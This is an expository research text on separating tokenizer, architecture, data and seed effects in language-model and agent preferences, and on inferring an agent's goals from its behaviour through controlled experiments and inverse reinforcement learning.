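Researchers can study free choice more directly by asking a model for any number in a range, since every number is a correct answer. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) tested three related Qwen models this way. For each number, they calculated the probability that the model writes its digits followed by a non-digit, then divided that by the total for all thirty numbers. An even spread would give each number a share of 0.033. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a share of 0.79, and a variant of it gave 17 a share of 0.82. Qwen3-8B gave 0.53 to 15 and 0.47 to 17.

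These models write 17 as "1" followed by "7", so a choice between 15 and 17 depends on the second token. Huang and Liu increased the activation of one neuron in Qwen3-4B just before the answer, and removed the change before the model processed the "1". The answer still changed from 17 to 15:

| | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 1 |
| Share of 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
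| Share of 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Log-odds of 7 over 5 after the "1" | +0.390 | −0.030 |

The visible text was identical in both runs when the model chose the second digit, but the runs differed in the keys and values that the attention layers had stored for the position before the answer. Swapping these vectors between the runs in just two layers moved the log-odds by about 68% of the original difference.

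Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the answer switched. The margin between 15 and 17 was only 0.39 in log-odds, compared with a median of 19.8 across 18 prompts. The edit lowered the log-odds of 17 over 15 in all 18, by an average of 0.284. With a wording outside that set, it lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17.

The same neuron had a much larger effect when the range was 1 to 40. Setting it to zero raised the share of sampled answers that were 17 from 2% to 77%, on wordings not used to find the neuron. The neuron clearly influences the choice, but this doesn't explain why the model came to favour 17.

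The preference also depends on formatting. When Huang and Liu added the markers of an empty reasoning block before the answer on six questions, the average share of 17 rose from 0.284 to 0.854. This is weak support for a learned value, which should persist when only the presentation changes.

Huang and Liu state that the origin of the preference for 17 remains open, and they list tokenization among the influences that their task does not remove. Other evidence suggests that the tokenizer cannot be the whole explanation. Ansari computed number choices before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In all 15 pairs of models tested, the choices were less evenly spread afterwards, but the favourite number varied:

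| Model | Probability of 17 before tuning | Probability of 17 after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.178 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.069 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.199 | 0.957 |

After tuning, Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 a probability of 0.993. It has the same vocabulary as Qwen3-8B, according to *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026), so the tokenizer alone can't explain why the two models have opposite favourites. Tuning is the more likely source, though the prompts for tuned and untuned models also differed in format. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may reflect human habits of number choice, but could not test this because the data are not public.

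Qwen3-8B strongly favours 17 in Ansari's results and slightly favours 15 in Huang and Liu's. Ansari asked for a "random" number and started the model's reply with "Answer: ", while Huang and Liu let the model start its own reply. A model's favourite number may change with the prompt.

### Checks for an experimenter

A simple first check is to swap the options' names. If a model prefers the "Alder" plan to the "Quillwort" plan, the swap shows how much of that preference depends on the names. Names also carry associations, so a name's effect may not come from how it is tokenized. Isolating the effect of tokenization requires several names of each token length, matched as closely as possible for frequency and meaning.

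The experimenter should count tokens in the finished prompt, because a word often has a different token when it follows a space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved in every model tested when the space and the answer letter formed one token. This change also made Gemma 3 4B's confidence up to four times more reliable.

Labels are tokens too, and models favor some of them, such as the letter A, regardless of which option they label. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through positions A to D and found that some models avoided D. The letter and position changed together, so either could be the cause. ShelfSight avoided this problem by varying the two separately.

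Another option is to use numbers instead of letters as answer labels. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) found in *MORABLES* that the choice of labels had little effect on results, though some open-weight models were biased towards particular label tokens. The studies that Didenko and colleagues review report such biases in different directions, so it's safer to measure them for each model.

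If the model's probabilities are available, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing the same answer. A word of n letters can be split into tokens in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, or 32 for "coffee", though a split counts only if all its pieces are in the model's vocabulary. Ansari took the probabilities of each number with and without a leading space, multiplied each by the probability that the model then stops, and added the results. Without the stopping probability, the total for "1" would include cases in which the model goes on to write "17".

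Summing exactly over all splits is computationally hard, but Dong and Qin cite a finding that including the unusual splits typically improves the log-likelihood of text by less than half a percent. The most probable splits should therefore usually be enough, although Ansari did not measure how much probability the others held.

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens is a poor substitute because it can favour long answers. A two-token answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 would score log 0.1 and beat a one-token answer with probability 0.05, which would score log 0.05.

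Retokenizing a prompt changes its tokens but not its characters, so if a model's choice changes, the new split must be the cause. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) finds that models become partly insensitive to such changes during training. But an unusual split is unlike most of the training data, so a changed choice may be a reaction to unfamiliar input and weak evidence of how the normal tokenizer affects preferences.

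The most direct check is to compare models that differ only in their tokenizer. Comparing Qwen with Llama doesn't isolate the tokenizer, because their training data also differ. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights but different tokenizers. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, so the amount of text also varied with the tokenizer. It was 100 gigabytes for a tokenizer that works on single bytes and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's.

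The byte-based model was among the most robust to misspellings and similar changes. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers. In every language, changing the tokenizer had a larger effect than changing the seed on how well models predicted text. These results concern accuracy and prediction, but the 14 models are public, so researchers could give them all the same choices.

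### From strings to goals

An agent acts by writing text, so a small shift in token probabilities can have large consequences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how one different token can change a tool call and everything the agent observes afterwards. But an agent can tend to write a certain string without being disposed to bring about a particular outcome. If an agent picks the "Alder" plan because of its name, it should switch to another plan when someone gives that plan the name instead.

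Tokenization could affect a model's goals through training with reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model adds up over tokens, so the same content can get a larger penalty if it takes more tokens to write. The guide argues for this effect but does not test it with an experiment.

Dong and Qin give a mathematical example in which the tokenizer changes how a reward affects answers that the model never tried. Suppose a model can answer aa, ab, ba or bb, and receives a reward for ab. If each answer is one token, an update of strength λ changes the log of the ratio between ba and bb by

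λ(P(bb) − P(ba))

With P(ba) = 0.4, P(bb) = 0.1 and λ = 1, the change is −0.3, and the ratio falls from 4 to about 3. If each letter is a token, the update doesn't change the probabilities that follow an initial "b", so the ratio stays at 4. Dong and Qin prove that no reweighting of the update can remove this difference unless ba and bb are equally probable. The proof does not apply directly to neural networks, because the example stores the probabilities for each tokenization in separate tables, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many predictions.

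They also tested real networks. While training Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition, they kept the answers and rewards the same but split about one token in 25 into two. This changed the update 0.556 times as much as using a different batch of answers did. Splitting an early token had more effect than splitting a late one. The shifts pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could accumulate over training.

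The effect on the finished models was less clear. In 18 pairs of training runs on school mathematics problems, Dong and Qin split a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run without split tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 pairs, but its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. A tenth was also unrealistically high, since Dong and Qin found that decoding and re-encoding a model's output changed at most 0.08% of its tokens.

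Dong and Qin measured updates and accuracy, but not goals. To show that tokenization affects goals, researchers would have to train agents that differ only in their tokenizer. The training tasks would need two goals that earn the same reward but have names of different token lengths. Researchers could then test the agents on tasks where the two goals lead to different outcomes, change the names, and see which outcome each agent still pursues.

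## Separating architecture from training data and chance

Training agents that differ only in their tokenizer is one way to change a single possible cause of a preference, hold the others fixed and see whether the preference changes. An experimenter can also measure the network before training, retrain it with a new seed, train another architecture on the same data, train the same architecture on other data, or remove one component. Most of these controls require at least one more training run, so researchers who study large models often have to use substitutes.

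### Before training and with new seeds

An untrained baseline repeats the measurement on a network with random weights. This takes little compute, and a preference that shows up there cannot come from training data. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random sequences of tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which next token each network rated most probable. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so a network without preferences would rarely repeat a prediction. In one test, the most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as in a random baseline.

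The token that a network favoured before training depended on its random seed. In a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters, it was token 23,062 under one seed and token 20,694 under the next, whatever the length of the input. The architecture makes some favourite likely and the seed determines which, so an experimenter who tested only the first network might have wrongly concluded that the architecture favours token 23,062. The strength of the effect also varies with the architecture. In a small network of the Llama 2 type, the top token led in less than 0.1% of sequences, compared with up to 10.2% in the large GPT-2. Li and colleagues also found that enough of these early leanings survives training to distinguish two models that differ only in their seed.

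An architecture can cause a bias even if the untrained model shows no preference. In the earlier example of a signal supplied at two scales, the model favours neither copy until training gives the larger one more influence. An architecture can have a similar effect by making one feature quicker to learn, which no measurement before training will reveal. An untrained language model also can't understand its options, so its choice between tea and coffee can depend only on things like their position and tokens.

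Retraining with new seeds shows how much of a preference is due to chance. In the yellow-line agents, for example, the favoured colour could change with the seed. If chance alone gave each agent one of two preferences with equal probability, n agents would all agree with probability

(1/2)^(n − 1)

This is 25% for three agents, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Ten training runs are practical in a small maze, but for a language model, each new seed takes as much compute as the original pretraining.

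Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) offer a ready-made substitute in *PolyPythias*. They released language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten seeds, along with checkpoints that start before the first training step. Computing costs kept them from training larger models. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches, so comparing the finished models shows the combined effect of the two.

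Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size, but individual answers varied more. Agreement between models that differed only in their seed ended up at about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore get the same test score and still disagree on many questions, so similar accuracy is no evidence that they share a preference.

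### Changing the data or the network

Training another architecture on the same data also requires a full run, and it is hard to change only the architecture. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) came close in *Seq vs Seq*, with pairs of open models of up to a billion parameters. Each pair consists of an encoder and a decoder of the same size, trained on the same text. The encoder reads in both directions and learns to fill in missing words, while the decoder reads from left to right and learns to predict the next token.

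Weller and colleagues tested which pronouns encoders and decoders chose in sentences about occupations. Both favoured male pronouns, but encoders chose gender-neutral ones more often, which the researchers attribute to the training objective. However, the models also differed in reading direction and in how they were tested, since encoders filled a gap while decoders scored complete sentences. Any of these three differences could be responsible. The shared preference for male pronouns probably comes from the shared training text, though the models also share most of their design.

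The reverse control keeps the architecture and changes the data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) does this with eight architectures of dense retrievers, which are search models that represent queries and documents as vectors and match the closest ones. The researchers trained each on data in which they controlled the position of the relevant passage, and found that the data drove the direction of the bias. They also point out that earlier retrievers without a causal mask strongly favoured the start of a document. A preference for early text is therefore not enough to identify the mask as its cause.

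If repeating pretraining is too expensive, researchers can swap the data used in finetuning, a later and cheaper stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction data, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to give answers closer to a number mentioned in the question.

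Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. All three scores are low, so even the groups based on pretraining overlap a great deal. A test on fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same ordering.

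Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. Cross-tuning can show that a bias was present, at least in latent form, before instruction tuning, without showing which part of the earlier process produced it.

Outsiders can't run any of these controls on a large proprietary model because they can't randomize its weights or retrain it. Comparing two released versions is a poor substitute. When a model update reversed the preferred row in the shopping experiment, for instance, outsiders could not tell what the company had changed. The developer could run the controls, but they would be very expensive. The best alternative is usually to test a set of smaller open models of similar design, though the effect may change with size.

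### Removing one component

Removing a component before training tests something different from removing it afterwards. It shows whether a network can learn the preference without that component. Wu and colleagues did this with the networks they trained on answers placed first or last. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour only the first position, while networks with a positional encoding favoured both ends, even without the mask. The mask therefore makes the first position special, but a network with a positional encoding can learn the same preference from data without the mask.

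Removing a component after training shows whether the finished network relies on it. This takes no retraining, and anyone who can run an open-weight model can do it. But the rest of the network was trained with that component in place, so a change in behaviour may only reflect general damage. Disabling a different component of similar size helps to distinguish general damage from an effect specific to the first component. Researchers can't remove components from hosted models, so the nearest substitute is to vary the input, as ShelfSight did.

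### A U-shape from two recall tasks

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, combined several of these controls to find the cause of the lost-in-the-middle pattern. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from random weights, so no earlier text could have influenced the results. They gave each model lists of 64 random nouns.

In the first task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the second, it had to repeat only the last n items, with n drawn at random from 1 to 7. The item k places from the end was therefore part of the answer with probability

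(8 − k) / 7

for k up to 7. The last item was always part of it, the seventh from the end one time in seven, and earlier items never. A third condition combined the two tasks.

| Network | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama | Whole list | Near-perfect recall, usually starting with the first items |
| GPT-2 and Llama | Last few items | Better recall of the most recent items |
| GPT-2 | Both | U-shaped recall |
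| Llama | Both | Near-perfect recall, starting from either end |
| Recurrent network | Whole list | Best recall of early items, usually starting with the first |
| T5 | Whole list | No advantage for any position |

Recency varied with the task, but primacy is harder to explain, because nothing in the whole-list task rewards starting at the beginning. The researchers shuffled the order of the target answers, so the ideal model would give each of the 64 items the same chance of coming first. But if a program always outputs the most probable item, a model that gives the first item even a slightly higher probability will start there every time, so a very small bias can look like a strong preference.

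The last two rows of the table report tests of the architecture. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a summary forward. T5 is a transformer whose encoder lets every item draw on every other. Since only the recurrent network showed primacy, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy depends on both an even demand and one-directional processing.

The comparison supports this, but T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its direction of reading. For example, it has a separate encoder and decoder. A closer test would change only GPT-2's mask, so that all the list items can attend to one another. The conclusion also applies only to tasks that make every position equally useful, since the dense retrievers show that data can produce primacy without one-directional reading.

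The researchers then tested whether attention sinks were the mechanism. They disrupted the attention layers in which the first token received more than 0.8 of the available attention on average. In the whole-list task, recall fell across the whole list, and most for the first item. In the combined task, the recall curves of both GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. When the only task was to recall the last few items, recall hardly changed.

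This looks like general damage to recall as well as a loss of primacy. In a further test on GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention at other positions affected only nearby items, so the first token seems to have a special role. It may support recall of the whole list, with primacy as one consequence.

The pattern also appeared in a task closer to ordinary text prediction. Models received a list of symbols, then part of it again, and had to fill in what came next. When the questions covered the whole list evenly, with extra questions near its end, the GPT-2 models showed a pronounced U-shape. The U-shape was much shallower in the larger Llama model, so experiments on small models may overstate the effect in large ones.

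### How an untrained U-shape fits with these results

The U-shape that Chowdhury found before any training is compatible with the task affecting recall. It concerns influence on the output, whereas Salvatore and colleagues measured recall, and an untrained network can't recall items from any position. An architecture can give early tokens more influence while the task determines how the network uses that influence. The GPT-2 models had the same mask and residual connections in every condition, yet their recall patterns differed.

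The recency in the recall experiments also extends over several items, as the task demanded, and not just over the final token.

Influence before training could still affect what a network learns. Chowdhury argues that the training signal for each position shrinks by the same factor as its influence, so a network learns to use the middle of a text more slowly. This could explain how a task that needs every position equally leads to primacy. The effect can be overcome, because the transformers trained to recall whole lists did so almost perfectly, including the middle. Measuring influence and recall in the same networks from the first training step would test this explanation.

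### When an effect needs both causes

If primacy in a task depends on both the architecture and the demand, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it is architectural. Suppose an experimenter trains networks in all four combinations and measures how much more often than chance they start with the first item. These are invented results, in percentage points:

| | Even demand | Recent demand |
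|---|---|---|
| Reads in one direction | 40 | 0 |
| Reads in both directions | 0 | 0 |

The 40-point effect comes from the combination of architecture and task. Starting from the top left, changing either one removes all 40 points, so crediting each cause with what disappears without it would give each 100% of the effect. Starting from the bottom right, introducing either cause alone adds nothing, so each would get 0%.

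Giving each factor a percentage of the effect makes sense if the factors' effects are additive. Suppose the top row read 40 and 15, and the bottom row 25 and 0. One-directional reading would then add 15 points under either demand, and the even demand would add 25 points to either architecture. The architecture would account for 15 of the 40 points, or 37.5%. The effects are additive if the two diagonals have the same sum. In this example both sum to 40, whereas in the table they sum to 40 and 0.

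As in the swap test, this check should use log-odds instead of raw probabilities. But no change of scale would remove the pattern in the table, because three of its cells are equal and the fourth is different.

Surveys of existing models can easily hide such a combination, because the share of variation attributed to architecture or data depends on which models are included. If every model in a survey reads in one direction, all the variation in primacy will come from the demands of training, and an analysis will attribute 100% of it to data. If the models were all trained only on even demands, the same analysis would attribute all of it to architecture.

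### Preferences left over from earlier training

Some preferences look arbitrary in a test because the reason for them lies in an earlier stage of training. The key-collecting agent from the discussion of convolution is an example. In its game, the agent needs up to three keys to open the locks on the way to a gem, and it always has to collect them in the order blue, green, red. The researchers then placed it in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with each key and the gem in a separate arm. The agent could walk straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

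Training history is the obvious explanation, because the blue key had always come first. A direct control would be to train a second agent in the same game with the colours exchanged. If that agent started with the key that had come first in its own training, the order would be the cause. If it still preferred blue, the colour encoding would become a possible cause.

Adding a single number to every activation in a late convolutional layer changed which key the trained agent took first. With +4.8, it took the green key first in 94% of trials, and with −5.8, it took the red key first in 52%. It could still find its way through the maze in both cases.

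In the edited layer, activations were strongly negative in parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected objects. The agent probably switched to green because raising all the activations gave the later layers input resembling a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent into the remaining arm every time.

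The researchers can't fully explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key, but the edits show that this architecture can support a green-first policy as well as a blue-first one. The edits also show how the agent carries out its preference. The evidence for where that preference came from is its match with the training.

A second case concerns reward models, which score answers when developers train a language model on human judgements. Developers usually build reward models from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

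Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing instead. This is evidence against a simple token bias, which would favour the same words whatever the question.

These ten models came from various developers, so their training differed in many ways. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same human preferences and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With one set of about 77,000 preferences, it narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In other runs, training on about 100,000 preferences largely removed it. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from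 both after the same number of preferences.

The same contrast appeared in the original language models. Even before instruction tuning, Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to the achievement words and Gemma to the relationship words. This comparison used only nouns that were single tokens in both vocabularies, so differences in token count can't explain the contrast.

Because the preference data and training settings were the same, the difference must have come from the base models. The paper's title attributes it to pretraining, which is right if "pretraining" covers everything that went into the base model. Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, architecture, tokenizer and size. Text is the most plausible source of a contrast between achievement and relationships, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Isolating it would take two base models that differ only in their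 pretraining text.

### Matching results to sources

The table applies only if the experimenter has separated position, label and content, and used enough seeds to see how much the results vary.

| Result | Most likely source | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The preference is present before training and points the same way in every seed | Architecture | Training may strengthen, reverse or remove it |
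| Untrained networks each have a favourite, but it changes with the seed | Chance, in an architecture that makes some favourite likely | The favourite may not survive training |
| The preference is absent before training, then appears with varied data and disappears with another architecture | Architecture, through what it makes easy to learn | The training objective may have changed too |
| The preference changes with the data in several architectures | Training data | The architectures may share a component that matters |
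| Retraining on the same data with a new seed changes the preference | Chance | The architecture may limit which preferences are possible |
| The preference appears only with one kind of architecture and one kind of data | The combination | Few studies test all four cells |
| The preference stays with the base model when the later training data change | Something in the base model | Its text, architecture and tokenizer remain mixed together |
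| Disabling a component removes the preference and leaves other abilities intact | The finished network relies on that component | Training may have given the component this role |
| A hosted model's preference changes after an update | Unknown | The company may have changed the training, the design or hidden instructions |

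## Inferring goals once the biases are known

Once controls have shown which part of a preference comes from the architecture, an observer can use the rest as evidence about the agent's goals. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour based on an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Knowing the bias replaces part of that assumption with a measurement, but some ambiguity remains because any behaviour fits more than one goal.

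### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and searches for a reward that would explain it. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, this requires a behavioural model, a rule for how an agent with a given reward would act. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

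P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on, and β measures how reliably it picks the better action. The observer computes Q for each candidate reward and keeps the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

The inferred values depend heavily on the behavioural model. Suppose an agent takes the first of two options 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. If β is 1, the first option is worth 1 more than the second, and if β is ½, it is worth 2 more. If β is 1 and the agent has a built-in bias of 1 towards whatever comes first, the two options are worth the same.

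Skalse and Abate expect every realistic behavioural model to be somewhat wrong. They cite an experiment in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

### One policy, any reward

Without a behavioural model, the reward could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting an agent into a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An observer who sees the policy π knows only that

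p(R) = π

Take an agent that always chooses an apple over a pear. At least three pairs of planner and reward produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for pear |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Reflex: takes the apple whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

The reflex planner ignores its reward, so it would also take the apple if the reward favoured the pear. The whole proof is that an observer can construct such a planner for any policy and pair it with any reward.

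Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what it would do in every situation. All three agents in the table behave identically, so an observer who only wants to predict their choices doesn't need to tell them apart. The difference matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it values, or to predict what it would do with a better planner. Given a rational planner, the first agent would still take the apple, the second would switch to the pear, and the third would have no preference.

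### Why simplicity does not choose

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The reflex agent is close to this limit because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. The anti-rational agent is also hard to exclude, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program.

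They also conjecture that the reading people would find reasonable is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. An online critic objected that the reasonable reading might be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. The critic added that the argument would undermine physics too, since a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that everything happens exactly as it did.

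A coauthor of the paper replied that physicists want to predict events and would be finished if they had enough data, whereas splitting a known policy into a planner and a reward is a further step. The critic answered that physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. The paper does not prove its conjecture, as the critic says, but the rational and anti-rational readings are about equally simple even if the conjecture is false.

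### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which do not come from behaviour. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested several such assumptions on simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some agents were short-sighted, some overconfident, and some made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate the agents' planning, and the researchers used it to infer their rewards. They scored each inferred reward by how much of the true reward someone would collect by planning for it, as a share of the maximum:

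| Assumption about the agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| They plan optimally | 67.0% |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| They plan the same way in every task, and some of their rewards are known | 89.5% |
| They plan the same way in every task, and are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| They plan the same way in every task | 2.6% |

The last assumption fails because an anti-rational agent could also plan the same way in every task. Yet the method based on it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions after the walls had moved, compared with 63.6% for the next-best method. A model can predict behaviour relatively well and still get the goal almost entirely wrong.

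The researchers also replaced the neural network with an exact planning routine. On optimal agents, this raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%. On otherwise optimal agents that made random errors, the exact planner scored 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the planner learned from known rewards. An exact planner therefore helps a great deal when it matches the agent's decision process, but can do worse than a learned approximation when it doesn't.

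### What a measured bias contributes

For a choice between options i and j, let v be the value the agent places on each option and b the pull that comes from its architecture. If the two add up and β is 1,

log-odds of i over j = (v_i − v_j) + (b_i − b_j)

Choices depend only on the sum of the learned value v and the architectural bias b, so an observer can move any amount from v to b without changing the predictions. Controls such as retraining the architecture on other data can provide a separate estimate of b. Subtracting that estimate from the sum gives an estimate of v, much as ShelfSight's designers subtracted the effects of labels and positions.

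This rules out readings that treat the measured bias as a goal, but not the anti-rational reading of the behavior that remains. To rule that out, the observer has to assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it pursues. Treating a tendency to choose a particular label as a bias is also an assumption, because a model could in principle value the letter A for its own sake. The working definition of a learned value excludes this possibility by counting labels as presentation.

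A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so an observer learns nothing about them from its route. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the agent's decision procedure as well as its behavior. In their example, Alice has strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may believe from his confidence that his cards are better and want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls in both cases, but if she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is low.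 This evidence is only as reliable as the observer's understanding of what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder to establish in a neural network than in a program with named variables.

### Does the agent value nearness?

Suppose an agent has to take one of two identical gems, one five steps away and the other eight. Both earn the same reward, and there is no penalty for steps and no discounting. The agent takes the nearer gem 82% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.5, or 0.5 for each step of difference. The effect per step is the same at other distances.

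The agent may value nearness, so that a gem is worth 0.5 less to it for every step of distance. Or it may value the gems equally but have a distance bias of 0.5 per step, perhaps because its convolutions give nearby pixels more influence. Both explanations predict the same choice for every pair of distances, so more trials of this kind can't show which is correct.

They make different predictions once the agent can change the distances. Suppose one lever moves both gems four steps nearer and costs the agent 1 unit of value. If the agent values nearness, the move is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, for a net gain of 1. If it has only a distance bias, the move is worth nothing and it loses 1. A second lever pays the agent 1 and moves both gems four steps further away. With β at 1, the predictions are:

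| Choice | Agent values nearness | Agent has a distance bias |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearer gem | 82% | 82% |
| Pays 1 to bring both gems nearer | 73% | 27% |
| Accepts 1 to have both gems moved away | 27% | 73% |

The second lever is a control, since an agent that simply likes pulling levers would pull both. Before the test, the agent also has to learn what the levers do, in training that does not reward it for bringing gems nearer.

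If the agent pays for nearness and refuses money to give it up, that is good evidence that it values nearness. The opposite result is weaker evidence of a bias. An agent that can't plan ahead would notice only the immediate cost or payment, so it would refuse to pay and accept the money even if it valued nearness. The experimenter should therefore check that the agent will pay for a lever that brings something it is already known to want.

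Value and bias can also combine. If the architectural bias measured in controls is 0.3 per step, nearness itself is worth 0.2. The agent then gains 0.8 and loses 1 by pulling the first lever, so it should pull it 45% of the time, not 73%. This calculation assumes that the two effects add and that the bias is as strong in this agent as in the controls.

### How far behaviour limits future conduct

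The levers test one new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what past behaviour implies about new situations in general. They assume that:

- the agent acts as if it used a causal model of the world
- the model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, which they call grounding
- the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under that model
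- the observer can see this utility in the data

Even with all of this, past behaviour may not rule out any decision. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. It then has to treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One causal model that fits all the earlier data implies that treatment 1 helps 80% of these patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. Another fits equally well but implies 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which model the AI uses, and so cannot rule out either treatment.

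The data narrow the advantage of treatment 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8 across all the models that fit, compared with −1 to 1 without any data. The observer can exclude a decision only if some alternative beats it under every model that fits. Watching the agent in more environments can tighten the bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot exclude any decision from past behaviour if the agent learns that something in the environment has changed and the observer knows nothing about how.

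The same is true if the agent pursues its own goal and that goal's relation to the observed utility is unknown, as in goal misgeneralization. A partial link between the two helps. Suppose the agent's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the observed marker shows a healthy patient. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage is then −0.64, which is looser than −0.4 but tighter than −1.

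An architectural bias conflicts with the assumption that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect choices by excluding a decision only if an alternative beats it by more than a margin λ. Measuring the bias could show how large λ needs to be. If coming first in a list is worth at most 0.1 in utility, the observer can set λ to 0.1. Without the measurement, a cautious observer would need a larger margin and could exclude fewer decisions.

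### Motivations and belief systems

Experiments in which the right answer is known show how much an observer can recover in practice. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had the language model Llama 3.1 8B play a text-based dungeon game in 36 roles. Each role combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems", which are moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good".

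Classifiers trained on records of the games identified the agent's motivation in 98% to 100% of cases. Recurrent networks identified its belief system in 24% of cases and a transformer in 34%, compared with 11% for guessing. An agent that keeps taking treasure probably wants wealth, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, dutiful or calculating.

The classifiers identified motivations almost perfectly, but under favorable conditions. They chose from a complete list of possible motivations and had trained on labelled games played by the same model. The researchers designed the game's items so that agents with different motivations would act differently, and kept only games in which the agent's actions largely matched its role. The roles also came from prompts, so the study did not test whether an observer can discover an unfamiliar goal that an agent acquired through reward.

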